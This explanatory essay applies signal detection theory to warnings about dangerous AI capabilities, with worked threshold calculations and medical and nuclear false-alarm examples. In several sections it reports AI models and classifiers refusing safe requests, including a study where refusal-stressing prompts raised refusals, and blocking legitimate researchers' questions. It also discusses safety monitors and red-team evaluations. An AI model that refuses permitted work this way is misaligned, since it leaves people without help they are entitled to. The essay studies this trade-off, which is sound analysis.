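# When a bias toward false alarms is rational for AI danger warnings

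## What is a false alarm in a warning about dangerous AI?

A false alarm is a warning given when there is no danger, and a miss is a failure to warn when there is. Any system that relies on uncertain evidence will produce some of both, whether it is a smoke detector, a radiologist or a company testing a new AI model. Unless the evidence improves, the only way to have fewer misses is to accept more false alarms.

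The companies that build the most capable AI models now test them for abilities that could help someone do severe harm, for instance with biological weapons or cyberattacks. These tests are called capability evaluations. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's survey of practice, describes how developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, and then test for them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Test results are often uncertain, so a developer may miss a dangerous ability, which could put a dangerous model into public hands, or raise a false alarm, which delays or restricts a harmless model. Whether a developer should lean toward false alarms depends partly on how much worse one error would be than the other.

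### The four outcomes

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a "High" capability threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Suppose a developer tests a new model against a similar threshold for biological weapons. The model either can give such help or cannot, and the developer either warns or stays silent.

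| | The model can help a novice make a biological weapon | The model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer warns** | Hit: a dangerous model gets safeguards | False alarm: a harmless model gets safeguards it does not need |
| **The developer stays silent** | Miss: a dangerous model goes out without them | Correct silence: a harmless model goes out freely |

The hit rate is the share of truly dangerous models that set off the warning. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless models that set it off, not the share of warnings that are false. *Signal Detection Theory*, a lecture by the New York University psychologist Heeger, gives an example involving medical lawsuits. Of 10,000 cases, doctors handled 100 very badly, and 20 of those 100 led to a suit, a hit rate of 20%. Some people concluded that patients sue too little, but judging the system also requires knowing how many suits arose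 from the other 9,900 cases. If there were 99, the false-alarm rate would be only 1%, yet 99 of the 119 suits would be baseless.

A developer has to define the danger before anyone can fill in the columns of the table. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from a Washington think tank, argues that a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some actor's credible path to harm. Its evidence on biology is mixed. In one study, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. A warning about such a model would be a hit if the danger were defined as help with writing a plan, but quite possibly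 a false alarm if it were defined as help with finishing the laboratory work.

### Discrimination and the alarm threshold

Signal detection theory separates two factors that determine how often a warning system errs: how well its evidence distinguishes dangerous cases from safe ones, and how much evidence it requires before sounding an alarm.

*Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the idea with an invented group of patients whose eye pressure doctors measure to detect glaucoma. Glaucoma patients tend to have higher readings than healthy people. Everyone below 10 is healthy and everyone above 40 is ill, but a reading in between could come from either group. A doctor with only this measurement must pick a cut-off. A cut-off of 20 catches 90% of the glaucoma but wrongly diagnoses half the healthy people. Raising it to 35 leaves very few false diagnoses,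 but more than half of those with the disease go untreated.

Suppose many AI models take the same biology test, and some of them could help a novice build a weapon. The harmless models' scores form a bell curve around a low value, and the dangerous models' scores form a second bell curve further right. The curves overlap because a model can know the textbook answers and still be little help in a laboratory. The alarm threshold is a vertical line through both curves. The share of dangerous models that score above it is the hit rate, and the share of harmless models that do is the false-alarm rate. Both rates rise as the line moves left and fall as it moves right.

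Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks divided by the spread of the curves. As Heeger stresses, its value does not depend on where the line stands. If the curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, anyone who knows both rates can calculate it:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A longer paper by the same three psychologists, *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000), gives an example from breast cancer screening. A stricter threshold catches 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. A more lenient one catches 95 and wrongly flags 50. The formula gives a d′ of about 1.68 for the strict threshold and 1.64 for the lenient one, so the test's ability to tell cancer from its absence is almost the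 same at both. Switching to the lenient threshold catches 15 more of every 100 cancers but wrongly flags 30 more of every 100 healthy women.

So moving the threshold cannot improve the test. Better evidence can, by pushing the curves apart or making them narrower. It might come from a second kind of examination or from questions that track practical skill more closely. Two tests can have the same percentage of correct answers even when one has better evidence. In an example from the University of Birmingham, doctors catch 80% of cases with 20% false alarms, and an automated system catches 98% with 38%. Both are right 80% of the time when half the cases are real, but the automated system has better evidence (a d′ of 2.36, compared with 1.68 for the doctors) and a much more lenient threshold.

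Two experiments on AI systems show that a shifted threshold can easily be mistaken for a better detector. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) tested a model that inspects photographs of earthquake-damaged buildings. It flagged only 27.0% of the unsafe buildings in a test set and none of the others. After Zhou strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with fear, the model flagged 75.7% of the unsafe buildings, but its d′ fell from 1.52 to about 1.03. The reported figures imply that it now also flagged around 10 of the 28 buildings outside the unsafe class. The test set had only 65 buildings, so the size of the fall in d′ is uncertain, but there is no sign of a gain. The change may still be worthwhile if missing a hazard is much worse than making an unnecessary inspection.

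Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 language models safe and unsafe requests under varying system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. Every model refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. The effects on d′, a measure of how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, were smaller and varied in direction across models. Three of the 13, the leading commercial models, received only 28 to 30 requests each, so most of the evidence comes from the ten open-weight models.

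A high hit rate therefore proves little by itself. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) raises this problem in research on people who watch for rare targets over long periods. When these people start to catch fewer targets, they may be seeing less well or demanding more evidence, and researchers need the false-alarm rate to tell which. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar reasoning to attempts to provoke harmful output from a model. If an attack works 90% of the time on dangerous models and 90% of the time on safe ones, its result doesn't help the tester tell which kind of model they have.

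Where to put the line can be calculated from how bad each kind of error is and how common the danger is. People with identical evidence can reasonably disagree if they weigh the errors differently. Heeger gives the example of two equally trained doctors reading the same scan, one worried about missing a tumour and the other about needless surgery. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes a similar split over which AI companies outside auditors should examine. Some people would rather accept needlessly burdensome audits, while others would rather accept that a dangerous system might escape scrutiny.

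### Who warns and who must respond

A developer's judgment that a model has a dangerous capability is the slowest kind of AI warning. OpenAI first runs automated tests, having chosen in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a capability threshold. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the scores with other evidence. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. Top management accepts or rejects its advice. After a "High" finding, the company that raised the alarm also pays for the response, which is stronger security and, before release, safeguards against the relevant harm.

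The word "threshold" has two meanings here. A capability threshold is a level of ability in the model. The alarm threshold is the amount of evidence the developer requires before declaring that the model has reached that level. A developer can warn sooner without changing the capability threshold by requiring less evidence.

An automated classifier is a program that scores each user message individually and blocks or flags those above a cut-off. The software gives the warning and often carries out the response too, with human reviewers as backup for serious cases. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) treats a harmful message that gets through as a critical failure and a harmless message that gets blocked as a loss of usefulness. Much of that loss falls on the user, such as a biology student whose question goes unanswered. Other monitors check the model's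 output as it is generated. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines their false-alarm risk as the chance that a safe text triggers the alarm at any step, so a longer text has more opportunities to trigger it.

Companies also use such monitors on their own models during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one that pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

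A company or researcher who issues a public warning is addressing people who had no part in producing it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. Governments may respond to such a statement by tightening rules, rival developers by changing their plans, and anyone with computer systems to defend by repairing their software. Usually nothing obliges them to act, and they have to decide for themselves how far to trust the source.

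### Belief, alarm and action

Thinking that danger is likely, sounding an alarm and taking costly action are separate steps, but people arguing about AI warnings often treat them as one. In the breast cancer example of Swets and colleagues, the stricter threshold is a 5% probability of cancer. A radiologist who calls a woman back at 5% thinks the woman is almost certainly healthy, and may still be right to do so. The radiologist then chooses what to do next, such as taking another image, scheduling an earlier check-up or doing a biopsy, and each can have its own threshold.

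AI developers take different combinations of the steps. OpenAI undertakes to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a capability threshold, before any formal finding, so some action comes before the alarm. Anthropic's policy permits an alarm without the costly action. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company can signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed with its own model. A developer can also express doubt openly without raising an alarm. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added a caveat about confidently ruling that out.

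Showing that a danger was improbable is not enough to show that the alarm was a mistake. A good case for the alarm also does not justify every measure someone takes in response.

### Alarms that nobody can check

An alarm can be reasonable given the evidence and the stakes at the time, even if it turns out to be false. If the radiologist's estimates are accurate, 19 of every 20 women with an estimated cancer risk of exactly 5% have no cancer, but calling back every one of those 19 may have been sound judgment.

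Doctors can often find out whether an alarm was false. Heeger's method for measuring d′ uses only patients who have already had a biopsy, so the researcher knows who had a tumour. There is rarely an equivalent check for AI warnings. Suppose a developer warns that a model may help novices make biological weapons, adds safeguards, and no attack follows. The model may have been harmless, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody with the intent may have tried. Similarly, when a classifier blocks a question about a pathogen, the company usually doesn't learn why the user asked. In both cases, the response to the alarm removes much of the evidence that could have shown whether it was false.

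Laboratory trials with human participants come closest to a definitive check on a warning, but CSIS points out that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce the real setting. An alarm is better called "unverified" than "false" when nobody has established the truth. A count of warnings that no disaster followed includes both unverified and false alarms, so it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate or d′.

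The absence of a warning is no easier to check when the harm is rare. Kaur considers a tester who thinks it equally likely that a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. If the tester runs a benchmark of 520 prompts and sees no harmful output, the probability of the higher rate should fall only from 50% to about 44%. If both rates were ten times as high, the same result would lower it to about 7%.

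## How do error costs and base rates set the best alarm threshold?

The best alarm threshold minimizes the total harm from misses and false alarms over many cases. It depends on how harmful each kind of error is, how common the danger is, and how well the test separates dangerous cases from safe ones. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published the formula in 1954, in work on detecting electronic signals. David Green and John Swets set out the theory for psychologists in a 1966 textbook. In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* (1992), Swets applied it to problems such as HIV testing.

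### Deriving the rule

Suppose a developer has tested a model and now thinks it is dangerous with probability q. An alarm on a safe model wastes the cost of the response, C. Silence on a dangerous model forfeits B, the net loss an alarm averts, which is the harm the response would have prevented minus what the response would have cost. The developer should sound the alarm when the expected saving exceeds the expected waste:

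q × B > (1 − q) × C

Dividing both sides by (1 − q) × B turns this into a statement about odds:

q / (1 − q) > C / B

The developer gets q by combining the test result with the base rate p, the probability of danger before the test. Bayes' rule does this by multiplication. The odds after the test equal the odds before it, p / (1 − p), times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often dangerous models produce that result than safe models do. If 8% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones score exactly 70, a score of 70 has a likelihood ratio of 4. Putting this into the inequality and moving the base rate to the right-hand side gives the rule:

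likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [C / B]

Landy, also of New York University, derives the rule the same way in a chapter with the same title as Heeger's lecture. On a graph of the two bell curves, the likelihood ratio at any score is the height of the curve for dangerous cases divided by the height of the curve for safe ones. In the invented glaucoma data of Swets and colleagues, the curve for ill patients is about twice as high as the curve for healthy patients at an eye pressure of 30, and about half as high at 20. A doctor who sees equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, and thinks the two errors are equally bad, should put the cut-off where the curves cross. If missing an illness is twice as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side of the rule falls to 1/2 and the best cut-off falls to 20.

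The best alarm threshold is higher when the danger is rarer and lower when a miss would do more harm. Landy notes that airport baggage screeners and radiologists face both pressures, since bombs and tumours are rare and missing one is disastrous. Philosophers debate whether moral values should affect how much evidence a scientist demands before accepting a claim. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue from signal detection theory that values alone can't settle the amount, because it also depends on the base rate. Likewise, if missing an AI danger would be catastrophic, that is a reason for a low warning threshold, but the best threshold also depends on how common the danger is.

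### The probability at which to act

Solving the inequality for q gives an equivalent rule in terms of probability:

q > C / (C + B)

The right-hand side is the action probability, the lowest chance of danger at which an alarm is worthwhile. A radiologist who calls women back at a 5% risk of cancer is acting as though finding one cancer were worth 19 needless recalls, or 49 if the threshold is 2%.

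The rule becomes simpler if the response has the same cost, C, whether or not the danger is real. Suppose the response prevents a fraction e of a loss L. Then B equals eL − C, and the action probability becomes C / (eL). If the response prevents the whole loss, e is 1, and the developer should respond when the probability of danger exceeds C / L. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse uses the same comparison for an animal deciding whether to run from what may be a lion.

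*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives the medical version, in which e is the proportion by which a treatment reduces the risk of a bad outcome. It also multiplies the harm of treatment by how heavily the patient weighs that harm against the disease, so two patients with the same diagnosis can have different thresholds. Compared with safeguards that stop all the harm, safeguards that stop half of it double the action probability, and safeguards that stop 1% multiply it by 100. If the harm prevented (eL) is smaller than the cost of responding (C), the response isn't worthwhile even when the danger is certain.

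Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same bad outcome twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the loss. A similar mistake is easy to make with AI. If q is the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, then L has to be the average loss from models with that ability, including those that nobody misuses. A developer who sets L to the full loss from an attack assumes that every model with the ability leads to an attack.

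The probability form works only if the probabilities are accurate. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies it to software that scores possible cyberattacks. If a miss is ten times as costly as a needless investigation, an alert is worth investigating once the probability of an attack reaches about 9%, well below the 50% the paper treats as the usual default. The paper first adjusts the software's scores to match how often attacks really occur, since a raw score of 9% may not mean a 9% chance of attack.

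### A worked example

Suppose 2% of the models a developer tests could help a novice make a biological weapon, and missing one costs 500 times as much as a needless alarm (B = 500C). These figures are invented. The rule gives a threshold of

(0.98 / 0.02) × (1 / 500) = 49 / 500 = 0.098

So the developer should sound the alarm even when a score is ten times more typical of safe models than of dangerous ones.

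Landy gives the formula for turning this number into a cut-off on the test, in standard deviations above the average safe model:

cut-off = d′/2 + ln(threshold) / d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln(0.098) is about −2.32. If the test has a d′ of 3, the halfway point between the two peaks is 1.5, and the costs and base rate lower the cut-off by 0.77, to 0.73. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, 23% of safe models and 99% of dangerous ones score above that cut-off.

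To find the share of true alarms, apply Bayes' rule again:

share of true alarms = (p × hit rate) / [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate]

Of 10,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 9,800 are safe. The alarm sounds for 198 of the dangerous models and about 2,290 of the safe ones. This is the best system available with this test, even though only 8% of its alarms are true. If a needless alarm costs one unit, the errors cost about 3,440 units in total, compared with 9,800 for sounding the alarm for every model and 100,000 for never sounding it.

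With a d′ of 1, the cut-off falls to −1.82, far below the average score of safe models. The alarm sounds for 97% of safe models, so the developer would do almost as well by skipping the test and adding safeguards to every model.

| d′ | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Share of true alarms | Cost of errors per 10,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 97% | 2% | 9,700 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 56% | 3% | 7,060 |
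| 3 | 98.9% | 23% | 8% | 3,440 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 8% | 21% | 1,260 |

The weakest test has the highest hit rate in the table, because it flags nearly everything.

### When the test has to justify standing down

These results arise because the 2% base rate is ten times the action probability, which is 1/501, or about 0.2%. The developer therefore has enough reason to sound the alarm before running any test. A test can change that decision only if its result is reassuring enough to cut the odds of danger about tenfold. With a d′ of 3, 77% of safe models produce a result that reassuring, compared with only 3% when d′ is 1.

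Doctors face the same situation when a disease is likely enough to treat on suspicion. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, divide the possible probabilities of disease into three bands. The doctor should neither test nor treat in the lowest band, test and follow the result in the middle one, and treat without testing in the highest. The boundaries depend partly on the cost of the test. In the AI example, the test with a d′ of 1 saves about 97 units over 10,000 models, or about 0.01 of a needless alarm per model. If running it costs more than that, the developer should add the safeguards and skip the test. The test with a d′ of 3 saves about 0.64 of a needless alarm per model, so it is worth running at a much higher cost.

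This comparison assumes that the developer moves the cut-off to suit the base rate. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that calculations that hold a test's error rates fixed understate the value of testing. Here, if the cut-off stayed halfway between the peaks, the d′ = 3 test's errors would cost about 7,340 units, and it would lose most of its advantage over flagging everything. The d′ = 1 test's errors would cost about 33,900 units, which is worse than flagging everything.

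Kaur applies the rule to a common kind of reassuring evidence, a set of test prompts that draws no harmful output. The developer should release the model only if this result brings the odds of danger below C / B. Suppose a regulator treats an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts from even odds of danger. If an unacceptable model produces harmful output once in 100 prompts and an acceptable one once in 200, the regulator needs a clean run of 915 prompts. If both rates are 100 times lower, the regulator needs 92,097.

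In the 2% example, the clean result has to cut the odds about tenfold. By the same formula, that takes roughly 460 prompts at the higher pair of harm rates and 46,000 at the lower pair.

### How the best threshold moves

The next table keeps d′ at 3 and changes the base rate and the cost ratio, B / C, separately.

| Base rate | Cost ratio | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Share of true alarms |
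|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 99.9% | 54% | 31% |
| 2% | 500 | 99% | 23% | 8% |
| 0.2% | 500 | 93% | 7% | 3% |
| 0.02% | 500 | 77% | 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 5,000 | 99.9% | 52% | 4% |
| 2% | 50 | 93% | 7% | 22% |
| 2% | 5 | 77% | 1% | 57% |

Dividing the base rate by ten moves the threshold about as far as dividing the cost ratio by ten, but the share of alarms that are true falls in the first case, as danger becomes rarer, and rises in the second, as misses become less harmful relative to false alarms. A low share of true alarms therefore doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong. In the original example, the weakest result that triggers an alarm leaves only a 0.2% chance of danger, and that alarm is still worth sounding if people respond to it properly. The calculation would change if people discounted later alarms.

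The best threshold for an HIV test depends on how common infection is among the people being tested. According to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers chose thresholds for screening donated blood and left them unchanged when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Infection rates ranged from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. With costs held constant, the best likelihood-ratio threshold ranged from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors.

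One of these tests had a fixed threshold of 0.40. By the formula, that threshold makes sense for low-risk donors only if catching one infection is worth about 8,300 false positives, and for clinic visitors only if it is worth about three. The harm of a false positive probably differed between the two groups, since throwing away a pint of good blood does less harm than telling a healthy person they may have HIV. But no one had published a reason for the thresholds in use.

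The base rate can also determine which of two settings of a test is better, as with the strict and lenient mammography thresholds in the previous section. In general screening, where about 3% of women have cancer, the lenient threshold produces about 65 extra false alarms for each extra cancer it finds. In a referral hospital where 33% have cancer, it produces about four. A health service could reasonably choose the strict threshold for screening and the lenient one for the hospital.

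When a danger is very rare, even enormous stakes may not justify the false alarms. Swets and colleagues describe a proposed luggage scanner that would catch 95% of plastic explosives and flag 5% of harmless bags. It was expected to raise 5 million false alarms for every true one, which implies a bomb in about one bag in 95 million. The scanner would be worthwhile only if finding a bomb were worth more than 5 million needless searches. Inspectors looking for cracks in aircraft wings face a milder version of this problem. Missing a crack risks lives while a false alarm costs money, which favours a lenient threshold, but cracks are so rare that such a threshold could ground an unworkable number of sound planes.

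Landy reports that when experimenters change the costs or the base rate, people relying on intuition usually move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. Without an agreed threshold, different people may also use different thresholds. In the 1970s, the US Air Force had 121 technicians inspect the same 149 metal specimens for cracks with ultrasound. Their false-alarm rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%.

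The threshold should also change with the stakes. Qian (2026), in *Removable Defects*, considers systems that pass a task to someone else when a detector rates it too dangerous to attempt. As the loss from a miss grows, the same detector has to raise the alarm on weaker evidence, so Qian considers a system badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold.

### Why a better test beats a looser threshold

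A developer worried about misses can loosen the threshold or improve the test. Suppose the developer in the worked example has the d′ = 3 test and wants to halve the misses. Loosening the threshold would prevent about one more miss per 10,000 models, worth around 570 units, but add about 830 false alarms. This would make things worse overall because the threshold was already optimal. Improving the test by raising d′ from 3 to 4 would cut misses from 2.3 to 1.0 and false alarms from about 2,290 to 760.

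Swets and colleagues describe an experiment in which a diagnostic aid let radiologists either find more cancers or raise fewer false alarms. General radiologists read mammograms in their usual way, then later read them again while rating a checklist of visual features and seeing a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer based on their ratings. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the aid raised their hit rate from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept the hit rate at 67% and cut the false-alarm rate to 8%. In a referral hospital where 32% of patients have cancer, that means 42 more cancers found per 1,000 cases or 82 fewer false alarms. Swets and colleagues caution that the gains may have shrunk since then, because needle biopsies made false alarms less burdensome and radiologists may have adopted a more lenient threshold.

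A developer can also combine several tests. If their errors are independent, discrimination grows with the square root of the number of tests, so nine tests with a d′ of 1 are together as good as one test with a d′ of 3. In practice the errors are often correlated. Kaur calculates that if the responses to a group of 25 similar benchmark prompts have a correlation of just 0.1, the group provides about as much information as seven independent prompts.

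According to Qian, the amount of testing has to grow only with the logarithm of the potential loss, provided each observation is independent and helps to separate danger from safety. A tenfold increase in the stakes then adds a fixed amount of testing. That amount can still be large if each observation is only weakly informative. Kaur compares a prompt set with an expert red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign cuts the odds of danger ninefold. Suppose ordinary prompts draw harm once in 1,000 tries from a dangerous model and half as often from a safe one. The tester would then need about 4,400 of them, all without harm, to cut the odds by the same amount.

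### Capping one kind of error

Some people who set thresholds can't or won't state the costs. Swets and colleagues ask how many harmless people a hospital should detain to avoid discharging one patient who turns violent, and observe that no court has ever given a number. A common alternative is to choose the highest tolerable rate for one error and then make the other as rare as possible. This is called the Neyman–Pearson approach, after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proved in 1933 that the best way to do it is also to sound the alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds some value. The limit on the first error determines that value, so the person setting the threshold needs neither a cost nor a base rate.

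The cost of errors depends heavily on which error is capped. In the worked example with a d′ of 3, capping false alarms at 5% would catch 91% of dangerous models, and the errors would cost about 9,260 units, nearly as much as flagging everything. Capping misses at 1% would flag 25% of safe models and cost about 3,450 units, almost the minimum. That good result is partly luck, since with a d′ of 1 the same cap would flag 91% of safe models and cost slightly more than flagging everything.

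*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* offers both kinds of cap, on false alarms and on missed detections, for monitors of a language model's output. The paper identifies no other monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a limit on missed detections. In a test of factual accuracy, setting that limit low led to a high false-alarm rate, which was higher for Claude, which made fewer errors, than for Mistral. A guaranteed limit on misses does not ensure that the number of false alarms is acceptable. According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems have likewise specified a high hit rate but no limit on false alarms.

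*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* uses a different measure, the false omission rate, which is the share of cleared cases that are actually harmful. In the worked example with a d′ of 3, this rate is about one in 3,300. The measure is closer to what someone releasing a model wants to know, but it depends on the base rate. If dangerous models became ten times as common, the false omission rate at the same cut-off would rise more than tenfold.

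A cap on false alarms also implies a view of the costs. In the worked example, a 5% cap is the best choice only if a miss is about 32 times as costly as a needless alarm. If the base rate were 0.02%, the same cap would imply a ratio of about 3,200. Swets and colleagues argue that every threshold implies some view of the costs, and that stating this view invites criticism that can improve it. A cap is most defensible when it has independent support, such as a limit on how many alarms a fixed number of investigators can handle.

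### When the costs are very uncertain

An estimate of the harm from missing a biological-weapons capability could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. In the worked example with a d′ of 3, each factor of ten moves the best threshold by 0.77 standard deviations. The next table shows what happens if a miss is 500 times as harmful as a false alarm but the developer sets the threshold for a different ratio.

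| Ratio the developer assumes | Cost of errors per 10,000 models | Compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23,100 | 6.7 times |
| 50 | 7,260 | 2.1 times |
| 500 | 3,440 | the minimum |
| 5,000 | 5,180 | 1.5 times |
| 50,000 | 7,760 | 2.3 times |

In this example, underestimating the cost of a miss raises the total cost more than overestimating it by the same factor. Too many alarms can cost at most 9,800 units, from flagging every safe model, while too few can cost up to 100,000. This asymmetry depends on the base rate, so it doesn't justify caution in general. If only 0.02% of models were dangerous, flagging everything would cost about ten times as much as staying silent, and the asymmetry would reverse. Overestimating the cost of a miss a hundredfold would then multiply the total cost by 6.7, while underestimating it a hundredfold would multiply the total by 2.3.

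If the developer can assign probabilities to the possible cost ratios, it should use their average, because the expected damage from misses is proportional to it. Suppose the ratio is equally likely to be 50, 500 or 5,000. The average is 1,850, and the best threshold flags 39% of safe models, compared with 23% when the ratio is known to be 500. If the ratio is equally likely to be 5, 500 or 50,000, the average is about 16,800 and the best threshold flags 67%. When the ratio is equally likely to be higher or lower by the same factor, the uncertainty therefore favours more alarms.

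This result warrants caution because nearly all of the second average comes from the 50,000, so the policy depends on a single guess about the worst case. Someone who gave that case a 3% chance would get a very different answer. The cost of a needless alarm may be just as uncertain, and averaging over its worst cases moves the threshold in the opposite direction. The developer should compare the average net loss averted with the average cost of a needless alarm, including the chance that the response itself does great harm.

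A rough range for the ratio is often enough for the developer. If everyone agrees that the ratio lies between 50 and 5,000, the action probability lies between about 0.02% and 2%. They can sound the alarm for any model whose probability of being dangerous is above that range, stay silent about any model below it, and argue only about the models in between. The number of disputed models depends on the test. With a d′ of 1, about 68% of safe models fall in the disputed range, compared with 45% with a d′ of 3 and 18% with a d′ of 4.

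## What if responding to a false alarm is itself very costly?

In the previous section's worked example, a needless alarm cost little, so the developer had reason to respond to a 0.2% chance of danger. But that action probability, C / (eL), rises when the response costs more (a higher C) or prevents less of the harm (a lower e).

### What a response to an AI warning can cost

The most obvious harm from responding to a false alarm is delay. While a developer holds back a harmless model, people go without its benefits, and the loss grows every month.

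Safeguards also block legitimate research. A virologist working on a vaccine may ask much the same questions as someone trying to make a virus more dangerous, and a classifier that refuses one will often refuse the other. Some of the blocked work would have protected people from the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent, so blocking it both raises C and lowers e.

A cautious developer may lose ground to a less careful one. If a rival soon releases an equally capable model without safeguards, people who want to do harm can use that model, and the first developer's caution prevents little. Honest users can switch too, so the delay harms them less. But if the switch gives the careless developer more money and influence, caution could increase the total danger. In that case e is negative, and the response is a mistake however likely the danger is.

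Some responses also create powers that are hard to remove. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and a government that has used such a power once may keep it after the worry has passed. The harm from a false alarm then depends on how long the power lasts, which could be much longer than it takes to discover the error. But irreversibility can also be a reason to act on a warning, because a developer can end a delay but cannot recall a model that it has published for anyone to download.

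The next table adds these costs one at a time to the earlier example, using invented numbers. The loss from a miss stays at 500 units and the base rate at 2%.

| Response | Cost (C) | Harm prevented (e) | Probability of danger that justifies it | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay | 1 | 100% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Delay ten times as long | 10 | 100% | 2% | 1 |
| The same, plus 10 units of lost research | 20 | 100% | 4% | 2 |
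| The same, but half the harm happens anyway through a rival's model | 20 | 50% | 8% | 4 |
| The same, but lasting restrictions multiply the cost by five | 100 | 50% | 40% | 33 |

The developer should sound the alarm for the short delay unless the test result is reassuring, but for the response in the last row it should do so only if the result is alarming. If the test has a d′ of 3, the best threshold for the short delay catches 99% of dangerous models and flags 23% of safe ones, while the best threshold for the last response catches only 63% of dangerous models and flags 0.4% of safe ones.

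### Nuclear early warning

A country that launches nuclear missiles because of a false warning starts a nuclear war. Launching after a true warning mainly lets the country use its own missiles before the attack destroys them, and doesn't stop the missiles already on their way. If the gain from launching during a real attack is a tenth of the loss from launching by mistake, the country should launch only if it is at least 91% sure the attack is real. If the gain is a hundredth of the loss, it should be at least 99% sure.

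William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, doubted in 1979 that launching missiles on a warning made sense. In a memorandum since published by the National Security Archive, a research group, he argued that the warning systems were not good enough to show that an attack was under way. He also thought the launch would gain little, because the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos.

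On 9 November that year, computers at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. As the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains, software that simulated an attack had somehow passed from a test into the live display. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though he was not on board. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes.

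Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, recounted a false alarm that nearly reached President Carter. A military aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Carter would have had between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. The National Security Archive places these calls in the November 1979 incident, while Kimball (2019) dates them to another false alarm, on 3 June 1980.

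In November 1979 officers resolved the alarm by looking for independent evidence. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how, within minutes, they checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations, and found no sign of an attack. The simulation had affected the display but not the sensors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that officers were also sceptical from the start, because low tensions between the US and the Soviet Union made an attack unlikely.

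Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had less reason to assume peace. He was on duty at an early-warning bunker near Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 when the satellite system reported five American missiles. Earlier that month, the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people (WGBH, *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77*, 2017). The United States was also planning to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000).

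Petrov judged the alarm false, mainly because a real American attack would have involved a barrage of missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. In signal detection theory, a report of only five missiles had a low likelihood ratio, because a malfunction was more likely to produce it than a first strike was.

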